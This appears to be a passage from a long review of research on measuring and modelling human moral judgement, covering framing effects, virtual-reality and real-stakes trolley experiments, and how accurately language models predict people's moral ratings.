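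The matching task may push people towards this result. They have to answer with a number, which implies that some number of lives would be enough, so a person who thinks that direct killing is never justified has no good way to answer. Whatever the reason, a researcher who fits weights to people's choices will get different weights from one who asks for the trade-off directly. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) found a similar gap. People gave more weight to how well a treatment works, compared with quality of life, when they matched than when they chose or gave ratings.

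Preferences can also depend on which other options are available. *Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024) studied the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes A more popular. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for this, because it gives each option a fixed score, so adding a third option can't change which of the first two people prefer. Hao and Lewis found that some of these reversals are explained by differences in how individuals rank the features of the options. Whether the added option is clearly worse than A depends on that ranking.

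### Do framing effects make moral judgements unreliable?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who co-wrote several of these studies, uses framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgements are justified without support from any other belief. He argues that if someone's verdict reverses between equivalent frames, at least one verdict is mistaken, and that a way of forming judgements that often produces such reversals is unreliable. People who know this need independent support before trusting such judgements, so the judgements are not justified on their own.

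Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable judgements are unjustified, but thinks framing effects show that moral judgements are unjustified only if a frame is highly likely to determine any particular judgement. Sinnott-Armstrong has suggested that a 45% chance of error is enough to make a belief unjustified. Demaree-Cotton argues that judgements which are 80% reliable, and so have a 20% chance of error, are well below that threshold.

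However, the percentage of judgements that depend on the frame gives only a minimum for the percentage that are wrong. If 20% of judgements depend on the frame and each frame is equally common, at least 10% of all answers are wrong, because each affected person is wrong under one of the two frames. The other 80% may be right or wrong, since a person can consistently hold a mistaken view. Framing experiments therefore can't show that the true error rate is low.

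Demaree-Cotton also considers what would happen if several irrelevant factors were present at once, as they may be outside the laboratory. If three such factors each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgement, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. She points out that nobody had tested whether the effects combine this way.

Another reply is that the frames are not equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, whereas "400 people will die" suggests that at least 400 will. People who read the sentences this way have good reason to prefer the first programme. Demaree-Cotton makes a similar point about experiments that change who is acting. In one, an agent could save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among people who weren't philosophers, 53% said that a character called Jim was morally obliged to shoot, but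 only 19% said so when the agent was "you". Readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and Demaree-Cotton thinks this could be morally relevant. But among philosophers the figures were 9% for Jim and 36% for "you", so the explanation would have to account for both patterns. McDonald and colleagues say that researchers need to examine the objection case by case, and that effects of truly equivalent frames would still be evidence of unreliability.

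Framing experiments may also exaggerate the problem by concentrating on unusual and difficult cases. Russ Shafer-Landau, an intuitionist, insists that no change of wording would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture a child. Some intuitionists don't rely on verdicts about whether an act is wrong. They think people instead directly know which facts count for or against an act, such as the fact that it would kill someone.

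Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested whether framing changes people's judgements about what is morally relevant. Participants read trolley cases and rated whether the bystander's death counted against the act and whether saving five people counted in its favour. Calling the agent "Abigail" or "you" made no significant difference. But about a quarter of participants in one experiment didn't agree that causing a death counted against the act. In another, 17% gave inconsistent answers about the death across two trolley cases, and 20% gave inconsistent answers about the five lives saved. Andow suggests that some participants may have misunderstood the question, and claims only that the results shift the burden of proof to the critics.

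McDonald and colleagues add that the acceptable level of unreliability depends on the stakes. A small risk of error might not matter in a questionnaire, but could be too high when a judgement might break up a family.

### When different answers are consistent

A change in judgement is not a mistake if the facts have changed. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) studied whether people's judgements change in an orderly way when the facts do. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country certain to win a war should end it. The country could bomb civilians, which would make the enemy surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. It could also fight on with conventional weapons, which would spare the civilians, or combine the two.

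Participants judged 21 scenarios, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian killed. In the basic version, which everyone judged, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In addition, 845 people judged a version in which the civilians had supported the war, and the other 900 judged one in which the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues call the three versions frames, but willingness to take part in a war is morally relevant, so differences in judgement between the versions are not framing effects.

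Most of the scenarios offered intermediate options, and 71% of participants chose at least one. This counts against a theory associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, in which an emotional alarm prohibits harming bystanders and can't be traded off against other values. Under that theory, people would sacrifice either no civilians or all of them, apart from occasional slips. But in every version, 85% of the people who compromised did so at least three times.

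The researchers summarised the average answers with a function that gives every possible outcome a level of rightness:

$$v = \alpha^{1/\sigma}\, c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}\, s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Here c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved. The weight α shows how much the civilians count, and 0.5 means that they count the same as soldiers. The other parameter, σ, measures how strongly the answers respond to the number of soldiers saved per civilian. It was about 2 in all three versions. If it is exactly 2, and each civilian killed saves p soldiers, the outcome with the highest level of rightness saves this share of the soldiers:

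$$\frac{p(1-\alpha)}{\alpha + p(1-\alpha)}$$

| Version | α | Soldiers saved when p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 68% |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 56% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 33% |

The average answers shifted as one would expect if people think that those who chose to take part in the war should bear more of the risk. Most individuals followed the same pattern. Between their two versions, 78% of participants gave different answers. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a person who wavered 5% of the time on each scenario would change at least one of 21 answers about two-thirds of the time. However, 69% of participants never moved in the opposite direction, for example by sparing more civilians when the civilians supported the war. Fewer than 1% of simulated participants, whose answers were drawn at random from the real answers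 to each scenario, avoided all such moves.

The researchers also tested whether each person's answers within a version were consistent with a single ranking of outcomes. Suppose a participant prefers a bombing that kills a million civilians and saves 2 million soldiers to sparing all 2 million civilians and saving no soldiers. If the participant then rejects a bombing that kills a million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers, and spares all 2 million civilians instead, the two answers conflict, because the rejected bombing saves more soldiers and kills the same number of civilians. A person's answers to the 21 scenarios could contain up to 152 such conflicts. These are the results for the basic version.

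| Participants | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| People who chose compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: random draws from real answers to each scenario | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The 78% who changed their answers between versions were nearly as consistent within each version. Of these, 63% had no violations in the basic version, and 71% to 72% had none in the other two. In the versions they judged, 49% had no violations in either and 86% had seven or fewer in both. Most people therefore seem to have applied one set of priorities to unwilling participants and another to willing ones, rather than becoming erratic when the facts changed.

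Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people unconsciously weigh moral values against each other and choose the outcome that feels most right. They argue that conscious reasoning could not keep track of so many comparisons, and that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises. The second claim is too strong, because a person who always spared half the civilians, whatever the number of soldiers, would also pass the consistency test, apart from rounding to whole millions. The average participant sacrificed more civilians when each death saved more soldiers, and so didn't follow that rule, but some individuals may have used something like it. Participants also gave all their answers in a session of about 15 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would apply the same priorities a week later.

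### Context as a variable in a model

Context can enter a weighted sum like the one for kidney patients in two ways. With a single feature, and with z set to 1 if a certain circumstance is present and 0 if it is not, the formula becomes:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = a z + (w + b z)\, d$$

The term a shifts people towards one option regardless of the feature, and b changes how much the feature counts. In the war scenarios, willingness changed the weights. A model that ignored willingness would use the same intermediate weights for volunteers and conscripts, and so mispredict judgements about both groups.

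A constant shift changes probabilities near 50% the most. If a is 0.8, a probability of 50% rises to 69%, but one of 95% rises only to 98%. A constant shift therefore can't account for the order effects in the trolley cases, where acceptance of switching fell from 94% to 78% while the nearly even split over pushing hardly changed. The model would need a separate order effect for each case. Estimating such interactions soon requires a lot of data, since ten yes-or-no circumstances can occur in 1,024 combinations.

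Some circumstances may not be worth recording. Psychologists have tried to make people judge more harshly by exposing them to bad smells and disgusting film clips, and more leniently by having them wash their hands. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* finds signs of heavy publication bias in these experiments and casts doubt on whether the effect is real. There is much better evidence for recording the wording, the order of the cases and the type of task. The wording also affects the answers language models give.

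Including an irrelevant frame in a model improves its predictions, but makes it harder to say what the public's view is. In the disease problem, the model would predict that 72% of people support the certain programme when the wording describes lives saved, and 22% under the other wording. The average is 47% because the researchers showed each wording to half the participants. If three quarters of them had read about lives saved, the average would have been about 60%, and the same population would appear to favour the certain programme.

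## From written dilemmas to simulated and real choices

In most of the surveys described so far, people answered questions about written cases, and nobody was harmed. A model fitted to such answers may not predict what people do when they can see the victims, have only seconds to decide, or believe that somebody will really get hurt. Researchers have tested this by recreating the dilemmas in simulators and by giving people real choices about mild harms.

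### Steering a virtual car

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people wear a headset and drive a virtual car along a suburban road. Two obstacles then came out of the fog, one in each lane. Participants couldn't brake, so they used the arrow keys to choose which one to hit. The obstacles were objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Each participant made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

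The researchers' main model gives every obstacle a single number, its value of life. As in the kidney and Moral Machine models, the difference between two of these numbers determines the probability of each choice. The model also has terms for the lane the car starts in and for a general preference for left or right. When participants had four seconds to decide, the fitted values were 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man, and the difference of 0.64 gives the boy a 65.5% chance of being spared. The model is one-dimensional, so if a goat is worth more than a boar, and a boar more than a deer, the goat has to be worth more than the deer.

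Sütfeld and colleagues compared this model with two others. The richer one has a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, and the cruder one has a single value for each of five categories (empty lane, objects, animals, humans, and groups). They tested all three on choices they had not used to fit the models.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, 4 seconds | Accuracy, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
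| One number per pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value per obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value per category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

They concluded that a one-dimensional scale can adequately capture ethical decisions in such situations. The comparison supports a weaker claim, because the 909 choices at each speed amounted to only about six per pair, too few for the richest model to show whether people's preferences depart from a single scale. Its estimates put the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat, but a cycle like that could easily arise by chance from so few choices.

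The 91.6% isn't comparable with the roughly 77% that the best models reach on the Moral Machine survey. Many of the pairs in the driving task set a person against an object or an animal, and nearly everyone spares the person. The category model doesn't distinguish children from adults, yet it is almost as accurate as the model with a value for each obstacle. The researchers also excluded three people because more than half of their choices contradicted the model. Including them would probably have lowered the accuracy by a percentage point or two.

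The model correctly predicted 91.6% of choices when people had four seconds to decide and 80.8% when they had one. Much of this drop may be due to people pressing the wrong key. When one lane was empty and the other had an obstacle, people hit the obstacle in 2.8% of trials with four seconds and 12.0% with one, almost certainly by mistake. If slips were equally common in the other trials, the model would have correctly predicted about 94% of the choices people meant to make with four seconds. If it predicted intended choices equally well with one second, a 12% slip rate would lower its accuracy to about 83.5%, most of the way to the observed 80.8%. The slip rates are rough, since each comes from only about a hundred trials. Sütfeld and colleagues say they can't tell whether the decisions themselves became less clear-cut.

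### Should a car copy drivers?

In a commentary that shares the study's title, *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Keeling (2017) objected to using such data to program cars. Sütfeld and colleagues had argued that people's moral intuitions depend on context and contain no truth that holds regardless of it. Keeling read this as particularism, the view that no set of general principles determines what is right in every situation. Evidence that intuitions vary doesn't establish that view, since some of the intuitions may be wrong.

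Keeling also objected that facts about how people swerve don't show how a car ought to swerve. We excuse drivers for bad decisions in a collision because they have no time to think. Car designers do have time, so he would have them start from a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, instead of copying decisions made under pressure.

In *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) denied that they depended on particularism. They wanted to know how people decide in traffic, so they tested people in conditions resembling it. They proposed using the fitted values as a starting point, from which designers could remove factors that the law or a moral theory rules out. They also pointed out that moral theories disagree and can have unwelcome implications. For example, a utilitarian car might steer towards a cyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted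 cyclist is better protected.

The reply also cites the high agreement among participants who had four seconds to decide as a sign that their choices were far from arbitrary. This answers the objection that critical thinking breaks down under pressure, but people can also agree because they share a prejudice. If designers are going to correct the values anyway, collecting them with a headset rather than a questionnaire is worth the extra effort only if the two methods give different answers.

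### The same dilemmas as text and as a scene

Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, tested this in two experiments with six conditions in total. In the first, 85 people chose which of two potential victims to spare, once in a realistic scene and once with words on a grey background. About half used a headset and had roughly four seconds per choice, and the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In the second, 93 people used the headset for both scenes and text, with either about four seconds or less than two per choice.

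The pattern was much the same in every condition. People spared children in about 90% of the choices involving them, women and girls in about 60%, and the elderly in about 10%. The researchers concluded that virtual reality and text measure very similar constructs.

There were two exceptions. In the second experiment, participants spared the elderly more often in the realistic scenes than in the text. Someone who reads the word "elderly" knows little else about the person, which may make age seem more important. But some participants said they had trouble telling elderly figures from other adults on screen, so they may have spared some of them by mistake. The very short time limit also weakened people's preferences for the young and against the old, as one would expect if they made more errors.

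The evidence that the headset makes no difference is weaker. Different people used the headset and the screen, and the estimates of how much the headset changed the preference for children or against the elderly were too uncertain to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The study is therefore better evidence that choices change little when pictures replace words than that they change little when a full simulation replaces a questionnaire.

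### Simulations that changed the answers

Other researchers did find differences between written and simulated choices. In *Would you do it?* (2020), Niforatos, Palma and colleagues gave 30 people five versions of the trolley dilemma both on paper and in virtual reality, where they pulled the lever with a hand gesture. The single person on the side track was a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man. Participants sacrificed that person in 76.7% of cases on paper and 82% in virtual reality, a statistically significant difference.

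That is a difference of only eight decisions out of 150. The published test statistic also shows how many individual answers changed, because it equals the squared difference between the numbers of changes in each direction, divided by the total number of changes. A value of 5.33 and a difference of eight mean that ten answers changed towards pulling the lever and two changed away from it. The other 138, or 92%, stayed the same. People who repeated written dilemmas after a week reversed 14% of their ratings, so moving from paper to a headset seems to have changed answers no more than a week's delay did. This comparison is biased towards finding a small headset effect, because participants could more easily remember what they had just answered. The test also treated the 150 decisions as if they came from 150 different people, which exaggerates the significance.

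Their second experiment found a larger change. Another 30 people had to decide how to interrogate a man who had planted bombs. They chose physical torture in 2.1% of cases on paper and 7.5% in virtual reality, and a mixture of methods in 0.8% and 8.8% respectively. But the tasks differed. On paper, participants picked from a list, whereas in virtual reality they stood in a room with a loudly ticking clock and a suspect who refused to talk, and could try one method after another. Some of the extra torture may have come from people escalating when milder methods failed.

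The largest difference is in the footbridge case, which Francis and colleagues (2016) studied in *Virtual Morality*. According to Sütfeld and colleagues (2017), about 10% of participants endorsed pushing the man when they read the story, but in virtual reality participants pushed him in up to 70% of trials. For the ordinary trolley dilemma, Navarrete and colleagues (2012) found that about 90% of people diverted the trolley in virtual reality, the same as in written surveys.

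These results may differ because the dilemmas involve different kinds of choice. In the driving tasks, a collision is unavoidable and people mainly choose whom to spare. In the footbridge case, they must weigh a rule against violence against the chance to save more people. The psychologist Fiery Cushman distinguishes a mental process that evaluates actions from one that evaluates outcomes. A written account states that the reader would be pushing a man to his death, while a simulation can show the train about to hit the others. If seeing the victims draws attention to the outcome, it should matter most when a harmful action would lead to a better outcome. However, this explanation came after the results, and the experiments also differed in what people had to do. The 2019 study presented the same choice in words and pictures, whereas people in the footbridge simulation had to act instead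 of giving an opinion.

A dilemma's setting can also change people's answers, even when they are only reading about a hypothetical case. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the structure of a trolley problem into a more familiar setting. In the standard story, people judge an act differently depending on the role of the person who does it. In the familiar setting, this difference reversed. A model that had learned the effect of that role from trolley stories would have adjusted its predictions in the wrong direction.

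### Real shocks and real money

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, led students to believe that their choice would cause pain. In a laboratory, each student saw two cages, one with five mice and the other with one, connected to an electroshock machine. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, as the students learned straight afterwards.

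The researchers had 192 students make this choice in the laboratory. One or two weeks earlier, the same students had rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone to save others in ten written dilemmas. Another 83 students only read about the mice and said whether they would press the button. Those who only read about the choice were twice as likely as the laboratory group to leave the five mice to be shocked. So the real situation made people more willing to harm one animal to spare five, a shift in the same direction as in the footbridge simulation.

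*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of dual-process theories of moral judgement, separates the question of whether people respond alike in hypothetical and real situations from whether a survey predicts what they do. Bostyn and colleagues found that ratings of the ten dilemmas did not predict who would press the button. Chance errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain this, since the combined ratings had a reliability of 0.86. Personality measures such as empathy did not predict who would press it either, as Bostyn explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*.

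*Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019), a reply to critics, notes that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as about 0.15. But it also reports that the ratings had a correlation of only about 0.21 with the *hypothetical* answers about the mice, which is roughly 4% of the variance. The written dilemmas hardly predicted the answer to another written dilemma, so their failure to predict the real choice shows less than it first appears to about the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. Each student also chose only once, so some of the unpredictability may come from students who were nearly undecided.

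The ratings did contain some information about the real decision. The British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour* reports that, among students who pressed the button, those who had been more willing to sacrifice one person in written dilemmas pressed it faster and reported less doubt and discomfort. One would expect this if the choice was less evenly balanced for them.

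In a follow-up reported in the preprint *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive real, painful electric shocks or to shock a third person instead. All three were working with the researchers. Participants had answered a series of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, as one of the researchers explains in Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. This time the answers moderately predicted what people did. The sample was much larger, and the victims were people, as they are in the usual dilemmas, so the mouse experiment may have underestimated how well questionnaires can predict behaviour.

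Each participant made the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time. Most of them switched to share the pain more equally, which is reasonable once somebody has already received a shock. A researcher who treated the second choice as a repeat of the first would count these people as inconsistent. A value-of-life model would not predict these switches unless it had a record of who had been hurt before.

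Participants in the mouse and shock experiments had nothing to gain from either choice. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, had people choose between money for themselves and sparing someone else electric shocks. People were more willing to harm the other person for profit when the money and shocks were real than when they only imagined the choice. The gap narrowed as the researchers added detail to the imagined version.

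The gap doesn't always run in the same direction. Colman (2019), in a commentary on the mouse experiment, describes a trolley problem about meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch so that one child lost a meal instead of five others. In the real decision, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants clicked the switch, and people were less willing to sacrifice the one child than in a hypothetical version. Colman suggests that people overestimate how bad a physical sensation such as a shock will be, which would make them more reluctant to inflict it in imagination than in reality. They would not make the same mistake about a missed meal. If that is right, researchers can't correct hypothetical answers by adding the same amount to all of them.

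### Does the model fail, or has the target changed?

A model fitted to written answers can mispredict behaviour because it lacks inputs that matter in the real situation. People who read about a shock don't hear the clock or see the mice. If this is the reason, researchers could repair the model by adding the missing inputs or refitting its weights to some real choices. The experiment in which added detail brought imagined choices closer to real ones supports this explanation.

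Alternatively, predicting what people judge and predicting what they do may be different tasks. Someone can sincerely think it wrong to take money at another person's expense and take it anyway. A model of that person's judgements would still be correct, but adding facts about the situation wouldn't make it a model of their behaviour.

The students who only read about the mice said whether they *would* press the button, not whether they thought pressing it was right. Only the ten earlier dilemmas asked for moral judgements, and those were about other cases. The mouse experiment therefore can't show that people acted against their moral judgement of the choice they faced.

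Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025), in *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, used the same situations to study both judgement and action. Player A could take bonus points, which left player B with nothing, or give up the bonus and let B keep the points B had earned. Players exchanged their points for money at the end. Seventy-five people judged how socially appropriate each choice was, and 70 others made the choices as player A.

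Across situations, the average judgement of the selfish choice accounted for 77% of the variance in how often people made it. But people made selfish choices 67% of the time, even though they rated them as inappropriate on average. A model of the judgements, used to predict behaviour, would therefore have ranked the situations well by how often people acted selfishly but been badly wrong about what most people would do.

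The researchers then had 72 new people do both tasks. The averages again matched closely, with 85% of the variance explained, but how harshly a person judged selfish choices did not correlate significantly with how often they made them (r = −0.15, where negative means harsher judges were less selfish). In a further experiment with 358 people, the correlation was −0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variance.

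To find out why, Lugrin and colleagues fitted the same formula to both tasks. It gives the advantage of the generous choice over the selfish one:

$$\Delta U = \text{bias} + \gamma\mu\min(p_A, p_B) + \gamma(1-\mu)(p_B - \delta b) - (1-\gamma)\,\delta b$$

Here p is the number of points each player has earned and b is the bonus. The weight γ measures how much someone cares about good outcomes overall relative to their own gain, and δ can reduce the weight of the bonus when taking it means actively destroying B's points. The weight μ is 1 for someone who cares only about protecting whoever is worse off, and 0 for someone who cares only about the total number of points.

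Suppose that A has 6 points, B has 4 and the bonus is 5. With invented weights of 0.7 for γ and 0.8 for μ, no bias and a δ of 1, the result is 2.24 − 0.14 − 1.5 = 0.6, which favours the generous choice. Lowering μ to 0.1 with everything else unchanged gives 0.28 − 0.63 − 1.5 = −1.85, which favours taking the bonus. The fitted weights differed in this direction, with people giving more importance to protecting the worse-off player when they judged and to the total when they acted. Both tasks described the same payoffs, so a lack of information about the situation can't easily explain the difference, which supports the second reading.

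However, Lugrin and colleagues paid the judges for guessing what most other participants would say, so the task measured people's beliefs about the prevailing norm. Someone who sees nothing wrong with taking the bonus would still report that others disapprove. The judgements also varied much less between people than the actions did, which makes a strong correlation harder to find. Asking people for their own moral views might have shown a closer link with behaviour.

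## Language models as predictors of human judgement

The models fitted to kidney choices and driverless-car dilemmas receive a fixed list of features, so they can't make predictions about cases the list doesn't describe. A language model can take almost any case described in ordinary words, and nobody has to decide beforehand which facts matter. Some psychologists have therefore proposed using language models to predict people's answers, or even to replace participants in some experiments.

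### A near-perfect correlation

In 2023 Danica Dillion and three colleagues reported that moral ratings by OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings of 464 one-sentence scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, repeated the comparison with 30 of these scenarios, rated from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The correlations for GPT-3.5 and three other models were between 0.97 and 0.99.

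Most of this agreement comes from the choice of scenarios. All 30 described clearly good or clearly bad actions. People's average ratings ranged from 2.40 to 3.40 for the 16 good actions and from −3.49 to −1.96 for the 14 bad ones. A rule that gave 1 to every good action and −1 to every bad one would therefore also reach a correlation of 0.99.

The published averages let readers check how well a model did on finer distinctions. Among the bad actions, ratings by GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, correlated with people's at about 0.56. Among the good ones the correlation was about −0.1, so the model gave no useful indication of which good actions people rated highest. Both figures are imprecise because each group has so few scenarios, but the overall correlation of 0.99 clearly depends on little more than telling good from bad. The 2023 set also included neutral actions, which makes the task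 somewhat harder, but its range from atrocity to kindness inflates the correlation in the same way. Comparing a model with average ratings instead of single ones also raises the highest correlation it can reach.

A correlation can also be high when a model's ratings are too extreme. GPT-4o-mini rated the execution of surrendering troops −4 every time, while people rated it −2.49 on average.

### Small changes that reverse the meaning

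Schröder and colleagues then reworded the 30 scenarios to change their meaning, sometimes by altering only one letter. They recruited 400 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions, and kept the answers of the 374 who passed an attention check. They gave the participants and the models the same instructions, which included a warning that some actions might seem bizarre and that this was not an error. These are some of the average ratings.

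| Original action | Reworded action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner | … its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | … rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
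| Rescued an injured kitten from a tree | Rescued a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average between the two wordings, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Among the models, Centaur's ratings moved the most, by 1.25 points. Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1, trained further on about ten million answers from 160 psychology experiments, but its ratings moved only slightly more than those of Llama 3.1 without that training (1.18 points).

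On the reworded scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at only 0.46 to 0.64. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models respond to how similar a text looks to their training data rather than to what it means, and so can't stand in for people in new experiments.

Part of the fall in correlation would have happened even if the models' errors had not grown. The rewording removed most of the clear-cut cases, and the standard deviation of people's average ratings dropped from 2.9 to 1.3. If a model had a correlation of 0.97 on the originals and its errors stayed the same size, the narrower range alone would lower the correlation to about 0.87. The rest of the fall must come from larger errors.

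### The reply

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, answered the criticism with a larger experiment. Three of them, including Dillion, had also written the 2023 paper, so they are defending their own work. They took 72 of the original scenarios and wrote a new version of each, changing how much the action helped or harmed, how vulnerable the person affected was, or what the agent intended. They then collected ratings from 727 people representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity.

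Across all 144 scenarios, the correlation with average ratings ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The typical error in this table is the root mean squared error, in points on the scale from −4 to 4.

| Model | Correlation, original scenarios | Correlation, new scenarios | Typical error, original | Typical error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
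| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Qwen-3-32B came closest to people's actual ratings, although it is much smaller than the largest commercial models and its correlations were no higher than GPT-5's. Dillion and colleagues estimated how much the human averages vary by chance by repeatedly splitting the participants into two random halves. The mean ratings of the two halves differed by an average of only 0.23 points. The models' errors are several times as large, so even a model with a correlation of 0.97 can miss much of what is predictable.

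Dillion and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the fact that some of the reworded scenarios made little sense. It is hard to say what rating would be correct for rescuing a tree from a kitten, or for closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito". Participants found these scenarios more confusing than the new ones in the researchers' own set (average confusion ratings of 2.70 and 1.58) and disagreed more about how ethical the actions were.

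The models' errors were 1.08 points larger on Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario reduced this gap to 0.63 points. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

This answers only part of the criticism. With 30 pairs of scenarios, the adjusted gap could plausibly be anywhere between −0.21 and 1.08 points, so it might not have shrunk at all. Dillion and colleagues also concede that people may disagree about a scenario because it is morally difficult. If so, the adjustment hides a real weakness of the models. And GPT-4o-mini hardly changed its ratings even for scenarios that aren't confusing, such as a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners or a search for a briefcase's key.

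The two experiments also test different things. Schröder and colleagues kept nearly all the words and changed the meaning, which would mislead a model that relied on surface similarity. Dillion and colleagues set out to change the wording as well as the meaning, which would have given such a model more clues. Their results are good evidence that language models can predict average ratings of new, clearly written scenarios, but they don't show that the same models would predict accurately when one crucial word has changed.

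### Predicting one person's answer

Correlations are lower when the questions don't range from cruelty to kindness. Dillion and colleagues also used 36 questions about family values and gender roles from a survey in 32 countries. The correlation between estimated and actual country averages was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3. GPT-4.1's typical error was 0.66 points on roughly five-point scales, or about 16% of the range, compared with about 15% for GPT-4o-mini on the moral scenarios. The average answers to the family questions were much closer together, so errors of a similar relative size lowered the correlation far more.

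Individual respondents were harder to predict. The researchers gave Llama the sex, age, country, education, employment history and religion of each of 16,000 people, along with whether they lived in an urban or rural area, and asked it to answer as that person would. Across 547,419 answers, the correlation between the model's answers and the respondents' was 0.28, so the model's answers accounted for about 8% of the variance.

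These inputs give little information about any one person. Two Catholic women of the same age and education who live in the same city may disagree on most of the questions, but a model given only these facts cannot tell them apart. The personal models of kidney choices had an advantage because they learned from many earlier answers by the same person.

However, thin inputs can't be the whole explanation. The published correlations and errors imply that individual answers had a variance of about 1.56, while the country averages for the various questions had a variance of about 0.41. Suppose someone predicted every answer from a table of these averages, ignoring everything about the respondent except the country. The correlation with individual answers would be about

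$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41}{1.56}} \approx 0.51$$

The ceiling for a model given all seven facts must be at least this high, since the country was one of them. Llama's 0.28 is well below it, partly because the model had not learned the averages accurately enough.

Llama's mean squared error was 1.84. Always predicting the overall average answer, 2.86, would have given an error of only about 1.56. Llama's answers contained some information, but they varied too much. Role-playing may have contributed, because the model had to choose one answer even when the safest prediction lay between two options.

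Dillion and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5, from August 2025. Current models might do better, though newer models don't always match people more closely. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares models' judgements about how to allocate resources fairly with individual participants' answers. Models designed for advanced reasoning, including GPT-5.6-Terra from 2026, matched the participants less often than smaller models such as Phi-4-14B. The models matched people best where consensus was strong, which is also where the ceiling is highest.

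### Asking for the spread of answers

A model may accurately predict people's average judgement but not how much they disagree. Researchers, including Russo and colleagues, often estimate this disagreement by asking a language model the same question many times and treating each answer as if it came from a different person.

A model tends to give nearly the same answer each time it is asked a question. When Schröder and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini ten times about a man who stops his wife leaving home, the standard deviation of its ratings was 0.04, compared with 1.65 among people. Repeating the question measures randomness in how the model generates text, and there is no reason for this to match disagreement in a population.

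Dillion and colleagues therefore asked the models about the population directly. One prompt asked what share of participants would choose each rating. Another method used the model's estimates of the mean and standard deviation to draw a bell curve, cut off at the ends of the scale. The researchers measured the gap between the predicted and actual answers as the total variation distance:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

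Here p is the share of people who gave rating k, and q is the share the model predicted. The distance is the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another rating to match the real ones. If people split evenly between ratings of 2 and 3, a model that always answers 3 has a distance of 0.5, and one that predicts a 60–40 split has a distance of 0.1.

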